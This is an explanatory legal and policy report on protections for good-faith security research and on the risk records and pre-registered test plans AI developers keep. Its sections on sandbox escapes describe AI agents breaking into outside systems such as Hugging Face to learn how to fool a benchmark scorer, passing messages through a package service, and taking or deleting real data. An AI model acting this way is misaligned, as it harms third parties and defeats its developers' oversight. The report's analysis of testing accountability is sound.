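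## What protects security researchers who test in good faith?

Security researchers often start looking for flaws in other people's computers without permission, whereas a drug trial needs permission before it starts. The researchers may have no contract with the owner and no regulator to ask, and they use many of the same techniques as thieves. Governments and companies have therefore had to define what distinguishes an honest tester from a thief. Their definitions are a natural source of rules for AI tests that reach real computers.

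### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case under the CFAA, the federal hacking law, if the available evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The instruction is in section *9-48.000* of its manual for prosecutors.

To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use the results primarily to make that class of device or online service, or its users, safer.

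Suppose a researcher notices that a dental clinic's booking server accepts the manufacturer's default password. The researcher logs in, looks at one booking to confirm the flaw, logs out and phones the clinic that afternoon. Under the US Department of Justice's policy, a prosecutor should not charge this researcher. But if the researcher copies every booking and asks for $20,000 to keep quiet, calling it research won't prevent charges. The policy gives extortion as its example of bad faith, and the press release *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* warns that a claim to be doing research is "not a free pass".

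The requirement to avoid harm concerns how the researcher designed the work, so an accident doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If the clinic's old server crashes during the login, the researcher can still point to notes showing that they chose the gentlest available method and a quiet hour to try it. But a plan that accepted even a small risk of wiping the bookings would be hard to square with the words "any harm", however honest the motive.

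The policy gives researchers limited protection because it guides federal prosecutors but creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone, and they may have to inform the Deputy Attorney General's office if they reject its advice. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it also has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, so the clinic could still sue.

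### The copyright exemption and its gap

The Justice Department took its definition from copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who unlocks the program inside their own car could therefore break this law without entering anyone else's computer. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions, and the current set, in the Federal Register (2024), includes one for good-faith security research.

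This exemption is stricter about permission than the charging policy. The researcher must either work on a lawfully acquired device or have authorization from the owner or operator of the computer system. The exemption also requires "an environment designed to avoid any harm", while the charging policy refers to the manner of the work. The exemption's wording is arguably better for AI testing, because the environment is the sandbox, which a court could examine separately from the tester's intentions. The exemption expressly provides no defense under the CFAA or any other law.

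The exemption also covers only security research. Many people who study AI models look for other problems, such as biased or sexually explicit output, and in 2023 some asked for their own exemption. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported them, but in October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their platforms, which an exemption from the law on digital locks would not change.

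The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw some good news in the refusal, because the Copyright Office accepted that several common methods do not by themselves violate this part of copyright law. These include opening a new account after a ban and using jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safeguards. But breaking encryption to study a model's biases probably still violates that part of the law, and the CFAA may apply to some methods too. The Office also gave the researchers only its interpretation of the law, when they had asked for protection.

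### Private promises to people who test AI

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments to protect researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any that it had suspended by mistake. The second commitment matters because researchers often can't do their work without an account. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its system plagiarized other people's work.

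In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope and avoid disrupting them or destroying data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all their copies of the data.

Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that a company not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that power. The concern applies at least as strongly when a company judges its own tests.

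In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for companies that invite outsiders to report flaws, turned a similar idea into standard terms. A company that adopts its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, and to waive any terms of service that would restrict their research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will state, on request, that the research was in good faith. The statement covers any "unintended outcome" as well as security flaws, so it can include research on bias. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says that the Justice Department's wording does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

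HackerOne's statement lists conduct that may count as bad faith, such as withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. But it doesn't provide for an independent judge of good faith or expressly promise to restore suspended accounts, both of which Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Neither scheme can protect a researcher from legal action by a third party. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that company promises would not prevent criminal prosecution, and HackerOne's terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose Larch adopts those terms and invites a researcher to test its model. If the model gets into the clinic's server during the test, Larch's promise not to sue the researcher does not bind the clinic.

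### Portugal has a law and the UK has a plan

A statute can protect researchers in ways that private promises can't. According to *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (Cruz Santos, 2026), Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 took effect on April 3, 2026. The law protects some researchers from punishment even if they had no explicit authorization.

The law's conditions are strict. According to *A Safer Future for Security Research* (Woolslayer, 2025), a summary by HackerOne's policy counsel, researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and seek no improper financial gain. They must immediately report any vulnerability to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity authority and whoever is responsible for the data. They may not disrupt systems, alter data or copy more of it than necessary. The law also bans some techniques, including phishing, stealing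 credentials and installing malware. Researchers must delete any data they obtained within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw.

In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry proposed a draft law that would protect researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. In December 2025, UK Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defense. The UK government expects to change the law through a National Security Bill, according to *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change.

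The British defense may be very narrow. People briefed on the plan in May 2026 told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that it would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they couldn't confirm it was real. They would also need an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, and would have to carry out the tests personally. The plan did not address whether an accredited person could use an AI agent.

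The accreditation rule would make good faith easy to check, but a certificate is weak evidence of how someone behaved during a particular test. The Portuguese conditions are harder to check but much more informative about that behavior.

### The records that would prove it

Most of these rules ask for similar conduct, and a researcher can document nearly all of it.

| Conduct | Where the requirement appears | Record that would help prove it |
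|---|---|---|
| Having authorization | Copyright exemption, unless the researcher lawfully acquired the device; HackerOne, through the company's adoption of the terms | Dated permission, or the program's terms on the day of the test |
| Staying in scope | Longpre and colleagues; HackerOne | List of permitted systems, and network logs of the systems contacted |
| Designing the work to avoid harm | US Department of Justice; copyright exemption; HackerOne | Test plan, with reasons for choosing or rejecting methods |
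| Taking as little data as possible | Longpre and colleagues; HackerOne; Portuguese law | File-access logs and a record of deletion |
| Reporting promptly | Longpre and colleagues; Portuguese law | Time of discovery and a timestamped report to the owner |
| Using the findings to improve safety | US Department of Justice; copyright exemption; HackerOne | Correspondence with the owner, including any about money |

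The charging policy sets no deadline for reporting, but a researcher who kept quiet about the clinic's password for six months would struggle to show that the testing was meant to make anyone safer.

Unlike many of a developer's records, a researcher's can also often be checked against separate records kept by the owner of the tested system. If a researcher claims to have opened only one booking in a clinic's system, the clinic can check its server logs. Proving that someone didn't copy data is difficult, but the owner's record of how much data left the server comes close to proof.

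### Could a developer claim the same protection?

A developer rarely needs this protection inside its own sandbox, because it already has permission to attack the computers there. If its model gets out, the definitions of good-faith research no longer cover what the model does. Larch has no permission from the clinic, and it did not send its model there to find a flaw and get it fixed. OpenAI is in the same position with Hugging Face. METR's investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool a benchmark's scorer, which is not security research on Hugging Face's behalf.

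The US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith security research depends on why someone accessed the particular computer, and on whether the results mainly help computers of that kind or their users. A developer could reasonably describe the whole test as safety research that benefits the public by showing what a model can do, but that alone would not meet the definition. If it did, a company could use strangers' servers as test equipment as long as it published what it learned.

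Portuguese law looks more promising for a developer because it doesn't always require permission, but OpenAI's test would have failed several of the law's conditions. The agents took private data, altered a code repository and collected credentials, and nobody reported the break-in to Hugging Face while it was happening.

A different part of the American charging policy would help a developer more. Prosecutors will not bring a charge of access without authorization unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. A company that doesn't know its agents have entered someone else's server could be protected even if it ran the test carelessly. The protection would end if the company found out and left the agents running. Other factors in the policy favor prosecution, including the sensitivity of the affected system, the extent of the harm, and the use of a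 novel or sophisticated technique.

Several of the researchers' duties make sense for developers even though the protection does not, including prompt notice to the people affected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence of a link, and Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after identifying its first three incidents. Those times are fairly good if measured from when someone at the company understood what had happened. But security researchers usually know when they have entered a system, while Anthropic's logs had held the evidence for months. A notice rule for developers should also account for how long the evidence went unread, or it will reward companies for not checking their logs.

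The duty to stop applies even better to AI testing. British security researchers object to stopping at the first sign of a flaw because system owners often want proof before they act. An AI developer doesn't need that proof, since it was never trying to prove anything about someone else's server. It therefore has little to gain by letting an agent continue after the agent reaches a system outside the permitted list.

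A developer should remove stolen data from its working systems and keep it out of any training data, but the transcripts containing that data may be the best evidence of what happened. State attorneys general have told or asked OpenAI to preserve its records. A developer should probably seal one copy of the transcripts, log everyone who opens it, and tell the data's owner that the copy exists.

A court could also compare a developer's conduct with the rules it sets for outside researchers. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, outside researchers may do only what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists, and are expected not to take or delete data. During one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic did not intend that, but its rules for outsiders are evidence of what it considered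 careful, so it would have trouble arguing that its own tests needed fewer precautions.

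## What should be written down before and during a test?

A contemporaneous risk record is a dated file in which an AI developer describes the dangers of a test before it begins, then adds each warning and decision as the test goes on. It is the most direct evidence of what the company knew. Without something written at the time, outsiders cannot check what the developer's staff believed before the test, whereas the owner of a tested system can often check a security researcher's account against its own logs. The record is dangerous for a developer that was reckless. It is useful to a careful developer, although some lawyers think it is dangerous in that case too.

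### The contents of the record

The record should begin with the harm the team fears and how likely they think it is. Larch might write, "The model could reach a stranger's live server and delete data. We put the chance at about 2 percent because the supplier changed its network last month and we have rescanned only half of it." Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, and this entry shows how large the team thought the risk was and why. An entry that said only "low risk" would be nearly useless, because people use the phrase for anything from one chance in ten to one in a million.

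An auditor can also compare risk estimates with results. Suppose Larch records a 1 percent chance of escape for each of 50 tests, and models escape in three. If the estimates were right and the tests were independent, three or more escapes would happen only about 1.4 percent of the time. Larch has probably been underestimating the risk.

The team should then list every known route out of the sandbox, who checked it, when and how, and which weaknesses remain. Listing a weakness proves that the company knew about it, but the list also distinguishes a team that searched thoroughly and missed a route from a team that never looked, which is often the difference between an accident and negligence. The sandbox's configuration files are worth keeping with the list. *Operational Agency* proposes treating an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for its makers' standard of care, and a court could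 treat a sandbox the same way.

The alternatives help show whether the risk was justifiable. Larch could have used a weaker model, run fewer copies, or put the software the model needed inside the sandbox and cut the connection. For each option it rejected, the team should record its reason and the downsides of that decision, including any likely harm to outsiders. A court can then tell whether Larch took the risk because it had no better way to learn something important or because it wanted to finish a couple of days sooner.

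The record should also name the person who approved the test and list what that person had read. For OpenAI's July 7 restart, such a list would show whether the approver knew about the earlier warnings.

Anyone who objects should be able to record the objection in their own words, and the approver should write an answer underneath. The objection proves that the approver was told about the risk, and the answer is the best evidence that they took it seriously. Reasons written at the time are also good evidence that the approver honestly believed the risk was small, which matters under the test in *Farmer*.

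During the test, the team should record each alert, who saw it and what they decided, along with anything the model does that surprises them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document capability discoveries throughout development and pause to assess the unexpected ones. OpenAI staff made such a discovery in May, when they noticed that an agent was using the package service for messages. If they had entered it in a shared record, the people who had to judge the June 27 alert might have known about it.

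### One alert, recorded twice

Suppose Larch is running 40 agents over a weekend when its network monitor reports that one of them has contacted an unfamiliar address. A careful team might write:

> **Alert 17, Saturday 02:14.** Agent 6 sent three requests to an address that is not on the permitted list, and the third got a reply. Osei (on call) read the alert at 02:19. We don't know who owns the address or whether other agents can reach it. Osei puts the chance that it is an outside system at 1 in 5. We traced a similar alert on Thursday (no. 12) to the supplier's clock server, but this is a different address. We could keep going and watch, cut the network and continue offline, or stop everything. Varga objected to stopping because we would lose two days of results and the supplier has caused false alarms before. Lind (test lead) answered that the supplier can't identify the address until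 morning and that we don't yet know which connection to cut. At 02:26, Lind stopped all agents and kept the logs. We will not restart until the supplier identifies the address and someone rescans the sandbox. Lind will write down the reasons for any restart.

A careless team might write:

> Sat a.m. More network noise from the sandbox. Had a look, probably the supplier again. OK to continue.

The short second entry puts Larch at risk. If the address turns out to belong to the dental clinic, the clinic's lawyer will point out that "more" and "again" suggest somebody had seen earlier alerts, and that "probably" suggests they had considered a worse explanation. Because the entry omits who made the decision, what they checked and why they blamed the supplier, Larch couldn't use it to respond, and even a sensible judgment would look like indifference.

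If Lind had let the test continue, the careful entry would be strong evidence against Larch. It shows that Lind knew there was a 1 in 5 chance of contact with a stranger's system, which most people would call substantial. But a record is useful as evidence of good faith only if it could also count against its author, depending on what they decided.

### How courts treat the record

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make it much easier to use a company's papers against the company than in its favor. The clinic can usually use Larch's risk record against Larch by showing that a Larch employee wrote it about a matter within their job (Rule 801(d)(2)).

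To use the same record as proof that its contents are true, Larch will usually need the business-records exception, Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of what it describes. Larch must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A qualified witness or a certificate must establish all this, and the court will exclude the record if the clinic shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. The exception covers opinions as well as events, so it can cover an estimate of risk.

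A developer that writes risk records only when it is nervous could therefore be unable to use its best memo as evidence, even though its opponents can use its worst. When the dispute is about state of mind, however, the developer can still offer a record to show why someone believed something. A clean scan is hearsay if Larch offers it to prove that the sandbox was sealed, but not if Larch offers it only to explain why the test lead thought so.

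Regular habits also give meaning to gaps, as with missing board minutes. Under Rule 803(7), if Larch normally logs every alert, the absence of an entry can be evidence that no alert occurred, or that nobody made a decision about one. (State courts, including the one hearing California's case against OpenAI, have their own rules of evidence, which are often similar.)

Rule 407 limits the use of later repairs as evidence. Suppose Larch installs live monitoring a week after the clinic loses its bookings. The clinic can't use the new monitoring to prove that Larch was negligent, because companies might otherwise delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The clinic can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that monitoring was feasible if Larch denies it.

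The rule applies only to measures that would have made an earlier harm less likely. In a suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, it would cover OpenAI's August reforms but not the repairs of July 5 and 6, which came before the intrusion. Hugging Face could use those repairs to show what OpenAI already knew. Courts have often declined to apply the rule to the investigation behind a repair, so a jury may see a candid review of an accident even when evidence of the repair is excluded.

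Federal Civil Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic records. As *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017) explains, a company that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant material, which usually means suspending routine deletion. If it doesn't, and the lost material can't be replaced, the court may order measures to cure the damage to the other side's case, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The court may presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, and even gross negligence doesn't meet that standard.

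If Larch deletes transcripts every 30 days and keeps doing so after the clinic complains, it may have failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, but the clinic would still need evidence of intent to get the presumption. OpenAI apparently erased the agents' message board by accident, so the erasure probably wouldn't lead to the presumption either. The board may also still exist in the storage OpenAI preserved.

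Courts can use Rule 37(e) against a company that loses its records, but not against one that never made any. If nobody at Larch writes anything about alert 17, the rule won't apply because no record was lost.

### The argument for writing less

Lawyers who advise companies to write less about danger often have the Ford Pinto in mind. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and Richard Grimshaw, who was 13, survived with terrible injuries. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) recounts that Ford's own crash tests had shown that an impact at 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like this one.

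The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. It found substantial evidence that Ford had acted in "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury, since the test results had gone up the chain of command to the executives who approved the car.

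Much of the evidence about Ford's managers came from Harley Copp, a former executive who had been in charge of the crash tests. Copp also described conversations in which two engineers worried about the fuel system and complained that management wouldn't pay to change it. Ford would have faced this testimony however little it had written down, so the usual view that it would have been better off without the tests and the paperwork is too simple. An objection that nobody writes down can still come out years later, and the company will then have no written answer to show.

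The Pinto memo, in which Ford supposedly put a price on its customers' lives, is also a poor guide. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo concerned American cars in general. The court relied on a different report, about how much Ford would save by deferring repairs to its fuel systems. That report was damaging largely because managers discussed it and then deferred the repairs.

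Still, companies have a reason to avoid knowing too much. In *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, Taylor (1993) argued that some manufacturers may avoid looking for defects because claimants generally need proof of a manufacturer's knowledge to win punitive damages. Taylor quotes two commentators who thought that inadequate testing is reckless only if the manufacturer knew that the product needed exhaustive testing and that any defect would cause serious harm. This standard protects AI developers less than most manufacturers, because several developers have said publicly that their models could be very dangerous.

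Experiments with mock jurors give a further reason for caution. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) presented car-accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service, varying whether and how the company had analyzed the risk. Jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost. Even sound analyses did not make punitive damages less likely, and companies that put a higher value on a human life received larger penalties, apparently because jurors anchored their awards on that value.

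These results are worrying for a developer that fills in the "alternatives" field honestly. But they concern companies that had traded safety against money, so they are much weaker evidence about how jurors would treat a company that found a danger and dealt with it. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the finding unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards also depended on how the parties presented the analysis at trial. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticized a related study by Viscusi and Reid Hastie that blamed jurors' poor decisions largely on hindsight.

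A developer can reduce the danger by writing down what outsiders could lose as well as what a precaution would cost. If the only figure in the file is what the company would save by skipping the precaution, the file will look like Ford's report.

### Sending the review through a lawyer

Companies also try to keep candid reviews confidential by having their lawyers commission them. Capital One, an American bank, did this after discovering a data breach in July 2019. It already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate such incidents. After the breach, Capital One and its outside law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services, now under the law firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first.

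Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One refused, relying on the work-product doctrine, which protects documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted that a lawsuit had been a real likelihood when Mandiant started work. But the bank also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and it failed because the scope of work was the same under the old and new contracts.

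How Capital One used and paid for the report weakened its claim to legal protection. The bank had shared it with about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). It had also paid part of the bill from its cybersecurity budget and relabeled the cost as a legal expense in December. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) suggested steps that might help companies claim protection in future cases.

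A risk record written before a test has an even weaker claim to privilege, because no accident has happened and no lawsuit is in sight. A developer that did keep its record confidential would also be at a disadvantage, because courts generally don't let a party withhold a document as privileged and also rely on it to prove good faith. For example, if Larch's lawyers succeed in withholding the careful entry for alert 17, they can't show it to the jury.

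The Virginia court mentioned a better arrangement, in which the retailer Target ran two separate investigations after a breach. One looked into how the breach had happened and the other served the company's lawyers, and a judge let Target keep the second confidential. An AI developer could likewise have its engineers keep an ordinary risk record and ask for legal advice in a separate document.

### Giving developers a reason to write

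Courts could hold missing records against a developer. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, dropped in 2025, took a similar approach to disclosure. As Kierans and colleagues describe, it would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, unless the provider proved otherwise. Such a presumption works well against a developer that hides its records, but it is harder to justify against one that never made any, unless it usually made them or had a duty to.

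Ordinary negligence law may already impose such a duty. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a lack of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer that keeps no record of its alerts would have similar trouble using industry custom as a defense, since keeping notes costs even less than a radio. The clinic would still have to show that the missing record contributed to its loss, for example because the next shift didn't know about an earlier alert.

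Taylor preferred a limited privilege, under which courts would protect a company's safety-testing data from disclosure when a claimant seeks punitive damages, so that companies could investigate freely. Injured customers could still win compensation, because under strict liability they don't need to prove that the company knew of the danger. That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI testing, where the clinic would probably have to sue for negligence and would need the warnings to show what a reasonable developer should have done. The privilege would also hide the evidence that best distinguishes a careless developer from a reckless one. It might be worth having a narrower privilege that covers opinions in a review after an accident but not the alerts, decisions and reasons recorded before it.

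Mandatory records seem the best of these remedies, whatever form the statutory duty takes. If every developer has to record the same things, no company can gain an advantage over its rivals by leaving known risks out of its records. Honest developers benefit too. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the U.S. Commerce Department, notes that accountability records can help injured people bring claims and help developers show that their processes were defensible. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear industry research, based partly on discussions with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough governance documents can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. This partly offsets the findings from the experiments with mock jurors, though the nuclear research concerned good governance as a whole, not documents that reveal a known danger.

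The main drawback of compulsory forms is that people can fill them in without thinking. Kierans and colleagues point to Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They want American standards to require developers to document risk trade-offs and the reasons for them. A regulator could also pay special attention to objections and the answers to them, which are harder to write mechanically than a risk rating. If a developer's staff have supposedly never objected to a dangerous test, the regulator should ask them why.

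The amount of record-keeping also has to be manageable. One record could cover a series of similar tests until the model or the sandbox changes, and software could log routine alerts. People would need to write entries only for alerts that might mean a model had left its permitted environment, and for every decision to continue or restart testing after such an alert.

Kierans and colleagues would also reward developers with good safety practices, through a federal certification program that caps their liability. They model it on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for American nuclear accidents to the maximum insurance available to the industry. A cap would encourage developers to keep records, but as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, it would not limit the harm itself. If an escaped model caused losses above the cap, its victims would bear the rest unless the government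 stepped in. Reducing punitive damages for developers with honest records would cost victims less, because the clinic would still recover its full loss.

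## What should a test plan fix in advance?

A developer's staff can show what standard they set for a test's result by filing the test plan beforehand, somewhere nobody can quietly change it. Researchers call this pre-registration. Like a medical protocol, the plan fixes what would count as dangerous before anyone sees the score. It complements the risk record, which shows what staff believed about the test's dangers.

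The order matters because every test involves many choices, and a team that makes them after seeing the results can usually find a reassuring combination. Suppose Larch's new model can break into an office network, and any one test set-up has an 80 percent chance of revealing this. If Larch picks one set-up in advance, it has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If it tries five independent set-ups and reports whichever it likes, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Larch could report that one without anyone lying, because someone may sincerely decide, after seeing the results, that it was the most realistic.

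A test plan's date proves little if its author already knew the result, as with executives' trading plans. A developer can rule that out by filing the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tried their methods on 14 existing models and then, on March 25, 2026, fixed their procedure and a rule for choosing which future models to test. Six models released later met the rule. A developer could do the same while still training a model, but would have to revisit the safety precautions if the model turned out more capable than expected.

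### The contents of the plan

Larch's plan for testing whether its model can break into an office network might contain these entries.

| What to fix | Larch's entry | What Larch can't do later |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a typical office network without human help? | Claim the test was about something else |
| Model version | The March 3 snapshot, before refusal training | Report the result of a weaker snapshot |
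| Safeguards removed, and why | Refusals off, because they would hide what the model can do; live monitoring stays on | Pass off a missing monitor as part of the design |
| Tools and network access | A command line and a fixed set of software; no internet | Describe a stray connection as intended |
| Compute and time limit | 50 attempts of up to four hours each, on a stated number of chips | Keep adding attempts until the average falls |
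| Dangerous result | Full control of the practice network in at least 5 attempts | Raise the bar after seeing the score |
| Who is told | The head of research within an hour; the owner of any outside system immediately | Say that passing on the news was nobody's job |

The plan should also say what would make Larch halt the test early.

The definition of a dangerous result is probably the hardest part of the plan to write and the most tempting to change. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on it while designing a test instead of debating it once results arrive. Its example is a model that can write code to spread through a network and cause damage 10 percent of the time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* suggests a different threshold, which is 50 percent reliability on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight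 hours. Both are illustrations, and there is no agreed standard.

Larch has to fix the number of attempts as well as the percentage score, because a developer can meet almost any threshold by testing too little. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts will fail all of the first five about 59 percent of the time, but it will fail all of the first 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time.

The plan should also fix the tasks and the scoring. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes an item on whether the plan gave criteria for including and excluding tasks. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their predictions, the exact prompts and the scoring scripts before generating any results. If OpenAI had lodged its July prompts in this way, outsiders could check them.

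### Changing the plan

Some plans turn out to be wrong. A task may be impossible, as many of OpenAI's were, or the scoring script may have a bug. The physics researchers had a sensible rule for this. If they found a flaw after running experiments, they would leave the original file alone, and it would remain the reference for the experiments already run under it. Any tampering would be visible in the history of their version-control software, which records each edit. (Whoever controls such a history can often rewrite it, so an outsider should hold a copy.)

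Each amendment needs the same details as a decision in the risk record and, most importantly, a list of the results the approver had already seen. Few people would object if Larch doubled the time limit before the first attempt, but it would need a good explanation if it saw the scores and then dropped the four tasks on which the model did best.

### What happened when medicine tried this

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

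This is probably because a heart trial measures many outcomes, and researchers who hadn't committed to a main one in advance could present whichever looked best as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome, so nearly half might have reported success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end.

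Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't prove that registration caused the fall. The sample contains no unregistered trials from the later period for comparison, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute was more directly involved in most of the later trials. Some rival explanations look weak. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed. But "registered" here means registered before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so some researchers may have registered when their trials were well under way.

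A second study, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), checked whether researchers keep to the plans they register. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified before starting, and found discrepancies in 58 trials (87 percent). The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the article disclosed it, so the discrepancies were undisclosed changes.

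All five journals were listed as endorsing a standard that requires authors to declare such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent them 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter it received and said that any interested reader could compare the documents. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial.

COMPare measured how often articles departed from their plans, but not why they did or whether the switches would have harmed patients. Some switches were surely innocent. The study also had no group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. It does give good reason to doubt that registered plans will be enforced unless someone is assigned to check them. If Larch lodges a plan, someone outside the testing team should be assigned to compare each planned measurement with the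 published one, and Larch should pay for their time.

AI developers testing for dangerous abilities usually hope to find nothing, so they face the opposite temptation from most drug researchers, who hope for a positive result. If registration works the way Kaplan and Irvin suspect, developers that adopt it should start reporting dangerous abilities more often. A regulator shouldn't take that as a sign that their models have become more dangerous.

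### Safety frameworks as advance commitments

Many large AI developers already have something like a standing plan in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. But a framework covers all of a company's models for years, and the company can rewrite it.

Most frameworks are also too vague to serve as a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks it assessed a median score of 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, got 34 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. A company can hardly break a commitment worded that vaguely, so keeping it is weak evidence of good faith.

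During the assessment, two companies weakened their wording without clearly explaining why. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. One of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds was AI substantially speeding up AI research, for instance to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared the speed with "historical rates", which lets DeepMind pick the baseline after seeing the result. Either company may have been stricter in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

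Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the deadline had led to rushed work. That may well be true, but a company that found the rule inconvenient would give the same explanation. Readers can judge the change for themselves because both it and the missed deadline are on record.

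The same revision dropped the requirement to specify evaluations in advance. Anthropic would instead have to argue that a model was far enough from the danger threshold. Its reasons were that predefined tests may miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

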